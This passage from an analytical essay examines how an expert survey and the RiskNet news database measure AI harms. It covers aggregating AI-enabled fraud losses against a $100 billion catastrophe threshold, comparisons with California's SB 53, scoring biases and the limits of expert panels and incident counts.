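The survey did not require the harm to come from a single incident. According to MIT FutureTech, which led the study with Queensland, experts estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". An expert could therefore add up losses from millions of separate frauds.

At least one expert counted the combined losses from many scams, writing that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale contains no such figure, but $20 billion a year for five years makes $100 billion. Another comment about fraud describes a single disaster, in which scammers use AI to deceive a person with access to critical infrastructure, and hospitals or the electricity grid stop working.

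The choice matters a great deal. UNODC estimates that scams in the Asia-Pacific region caused losses of roughly $88 billion to $114 billion in 2025 alone, close to the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion, although only part of that was due to AI. INTERPOL's worldwide figure of $442 billion a year would come to $2.2 trillion over five years if it stayed the same, and AI would pass the threshold if it were responsible for about 4.5 percent of that. In the FBI's data, about 4.3 percent of reported losses involved AI. The same share of the worldwide five-year total would be about $95 billion.

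These inputs are too rough to show whether the true figure is above or below the threshold. American complaints may not resemble fraud elsewhere, and some victims would have lost money without AI. But if every expert had added up losses this way, they would probably have put the chance of catastrophe from fraud much higher than 5 to 10 percent, even with mitigations. Many must have pictured a single event, attributed less fraud to AI, or thought that $100 billion in scattered losses didn't count as "catastrophic".

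The scale's wording encourages that last thought, because it describes a catastrophic financial loss both as $100 billion or more and as "economic collapse". Yet $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's annual output, and a loss of that size spread over five years and many countries wouldn't cause anything like a collapse. One expert similarly complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

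### A million deaths or $100 billion

Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion during a pilot test with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. The change is understandable, since a scale on which the present situation was already catastrophic would be of little use for ranking future dangers. But it also means that a harm can grow to $10 billion a year and not count as catastrophic because damage of that size is already familiar.

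The survey and the law also differ in how their thresholds compare deaths with money. The survey's top level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. In SB 53, the thresholds are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, so the figure is $20 million per person. The law therefore gives a person 200 times as much weight relative to money as the survey does. Neither set of thresholds is meant as an exchange rate, but the survey's thresholds let financial harm reach the top level much more easily than physical harm. An attack that killed 900,000 people would be only "severe" by deaths alone, though its cost would almost certainly put it in the top level.

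Several levels of the scale have no numbers. For harmful content, a catastrophe includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust", so years of fake media could in principle qualify. The scale has no clear place for an overloaded benefits office or court, unless an expert treats the delay as a restriction of people's rights. Saeri and colleagues concede that sudden, security-related harms may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual ones.

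The survey's severity scale may have missed part of what worries people about a slow harm. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth on the severity scale. However, the two questions had different respondents, because everyone could choose any risk as a top concern but rated severity only for risks they knew about.

The study's other measure has the opposite bias. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the overall severity score is an average of the five levels, weighted by probability. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a $10 billion loss, at level 4. Another has an even chance of causing $100 million, at level 3, or $100 billion, at level 5. Both score 4, but the second has an expected loss of about $50 billion, five times as much. Because the average counts the step from severe to catastrophic the same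 as the step from negligible to minor, it understates risks with a heavy tail of extreme losses.

In the survey, "weapons and cyberattacks" had an average severity score of 3.49 and "false information" had 3.44, so a government that ranked risks by that average would have little reason to prioritize one over the other. Yet the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8 percent for false information.

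The survey also treated each risk separately. Nobody estimated the chance that fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks would together cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone, so the results can't support or refute Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

The experts know about AI risks, but they aren't forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Previous research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer such a survey. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 took part, and others put themselves forward. About 79 percent of the panel lived in Europe or North America, so the countries that host scam centres had little representation.

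Different groups of experts estimated the risks from fraud and from weapons, which weakens the comparison between them. Ninety-three experts said they knew about fraud and 84 about weapons and cyberattacks, but the overlap is unknown. Averages can also hide disagreement. If one expert in ten is certain that fraud will pass $100 billion and the other nine think it impossible, the average is 10 percent, the same as if all ten had said 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophes were.

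The estimates are also dated. The survey's final round took place five months before an AI model first completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company, and a year before the institute reported that models could break into its hardest network. Experts surveyed today might well give a higher figure for cyberattacks.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* discloses that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Banks have an interest in who pays for fraud, but the paper reports that the bank didn't influence the results.

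The researchers argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks. The guidelines they cite come from American agencies that manage dams, where one failure can flood a town. A 10 percent chance of such a disaster would be intolerable, but a 10 percent chance that scattered losses will reach $100 billion worldwide is a serious problem that calls for a different response.

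Like SB 53, the panel put much of the responsibility on developers, though for a much wider range of harms. For almost all 24 risks, it rated developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators as highly or primarily responsible. One expert objected that regulators are no more responsible for fraud than judges are for crimes, because their job is to hold others to account. Saeri and colleagues also warn that sharing responsibility among many actors can leave nobody responsible, which fits scattered fraud under California's law.

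### Counting incidents in the news

Some researchers count harms that have already happened instead of asking experts about the future. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built what is probably the largest such collection, *RiskNet*, by using AI to search 683 million news records and existing incident lists. They found about 777,000 reports about AI risks and grouped 264,776 of them into 54,386 incidents. Fraud, scams and manipulation made up 11.75 percent, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18.16 percent.

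To count as an incident, a report had to identify a main actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. A story about a man in Leeds who paid a caller with his daughter's cloned voice would qualify. An article saying that thousands of pensioners lost money to such calls last year probably wouldn't, because it describes no particular event. The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the reports on AI risks because they lacked these details. The requirement makes sense for matching reports of the same event, but it removes much of the coverage of aggregate harm.

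The researchers also had to decide when two reports describe the same incident. They first tried a permissive rule that grouped reports A, B and C together if A matched B and B matched C. This merged chains of loosely similar stories into one "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection. They switched to a strict rule under which a new report must match every report already in the group. In a test with 351 known incidents, the strict rule produced 476, so the published total is probably too high. A court would face a similar choice if it had to decide whether 100,000 thefts were one incident, and its decision could determine whether the losses met a billion-dollar threshold.

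Even a perfect count of news incidents wouldn't measure harm. RiskNet's share for fraud implies roughly 6,400 incidents worldwide, mostly from 2021 to 2025. The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025 alone, from a country with about 4 percent of the world's population. Most people who lose $2,000 to a scammer never appear in the news. A count also ignores the size of the loss, so the Binance theft and a $2,000 theft covered by a local paper would each count as one incident.

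Trends are unreliable for the same reason. Editors may run every voice-cloning story while the crime is new and lose interest once it is common, so the count could fall while losses rise. About two-thirds of the reports that RiskNet grouped into incidents came from a commercial collection of Chinese news, so a change in that collection could look like a change in actual harm. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their counts as a complete measure of AI harm. To find out whether small harms are growing, a government would learn more by asking the same random sample of households every year how much they had lost.
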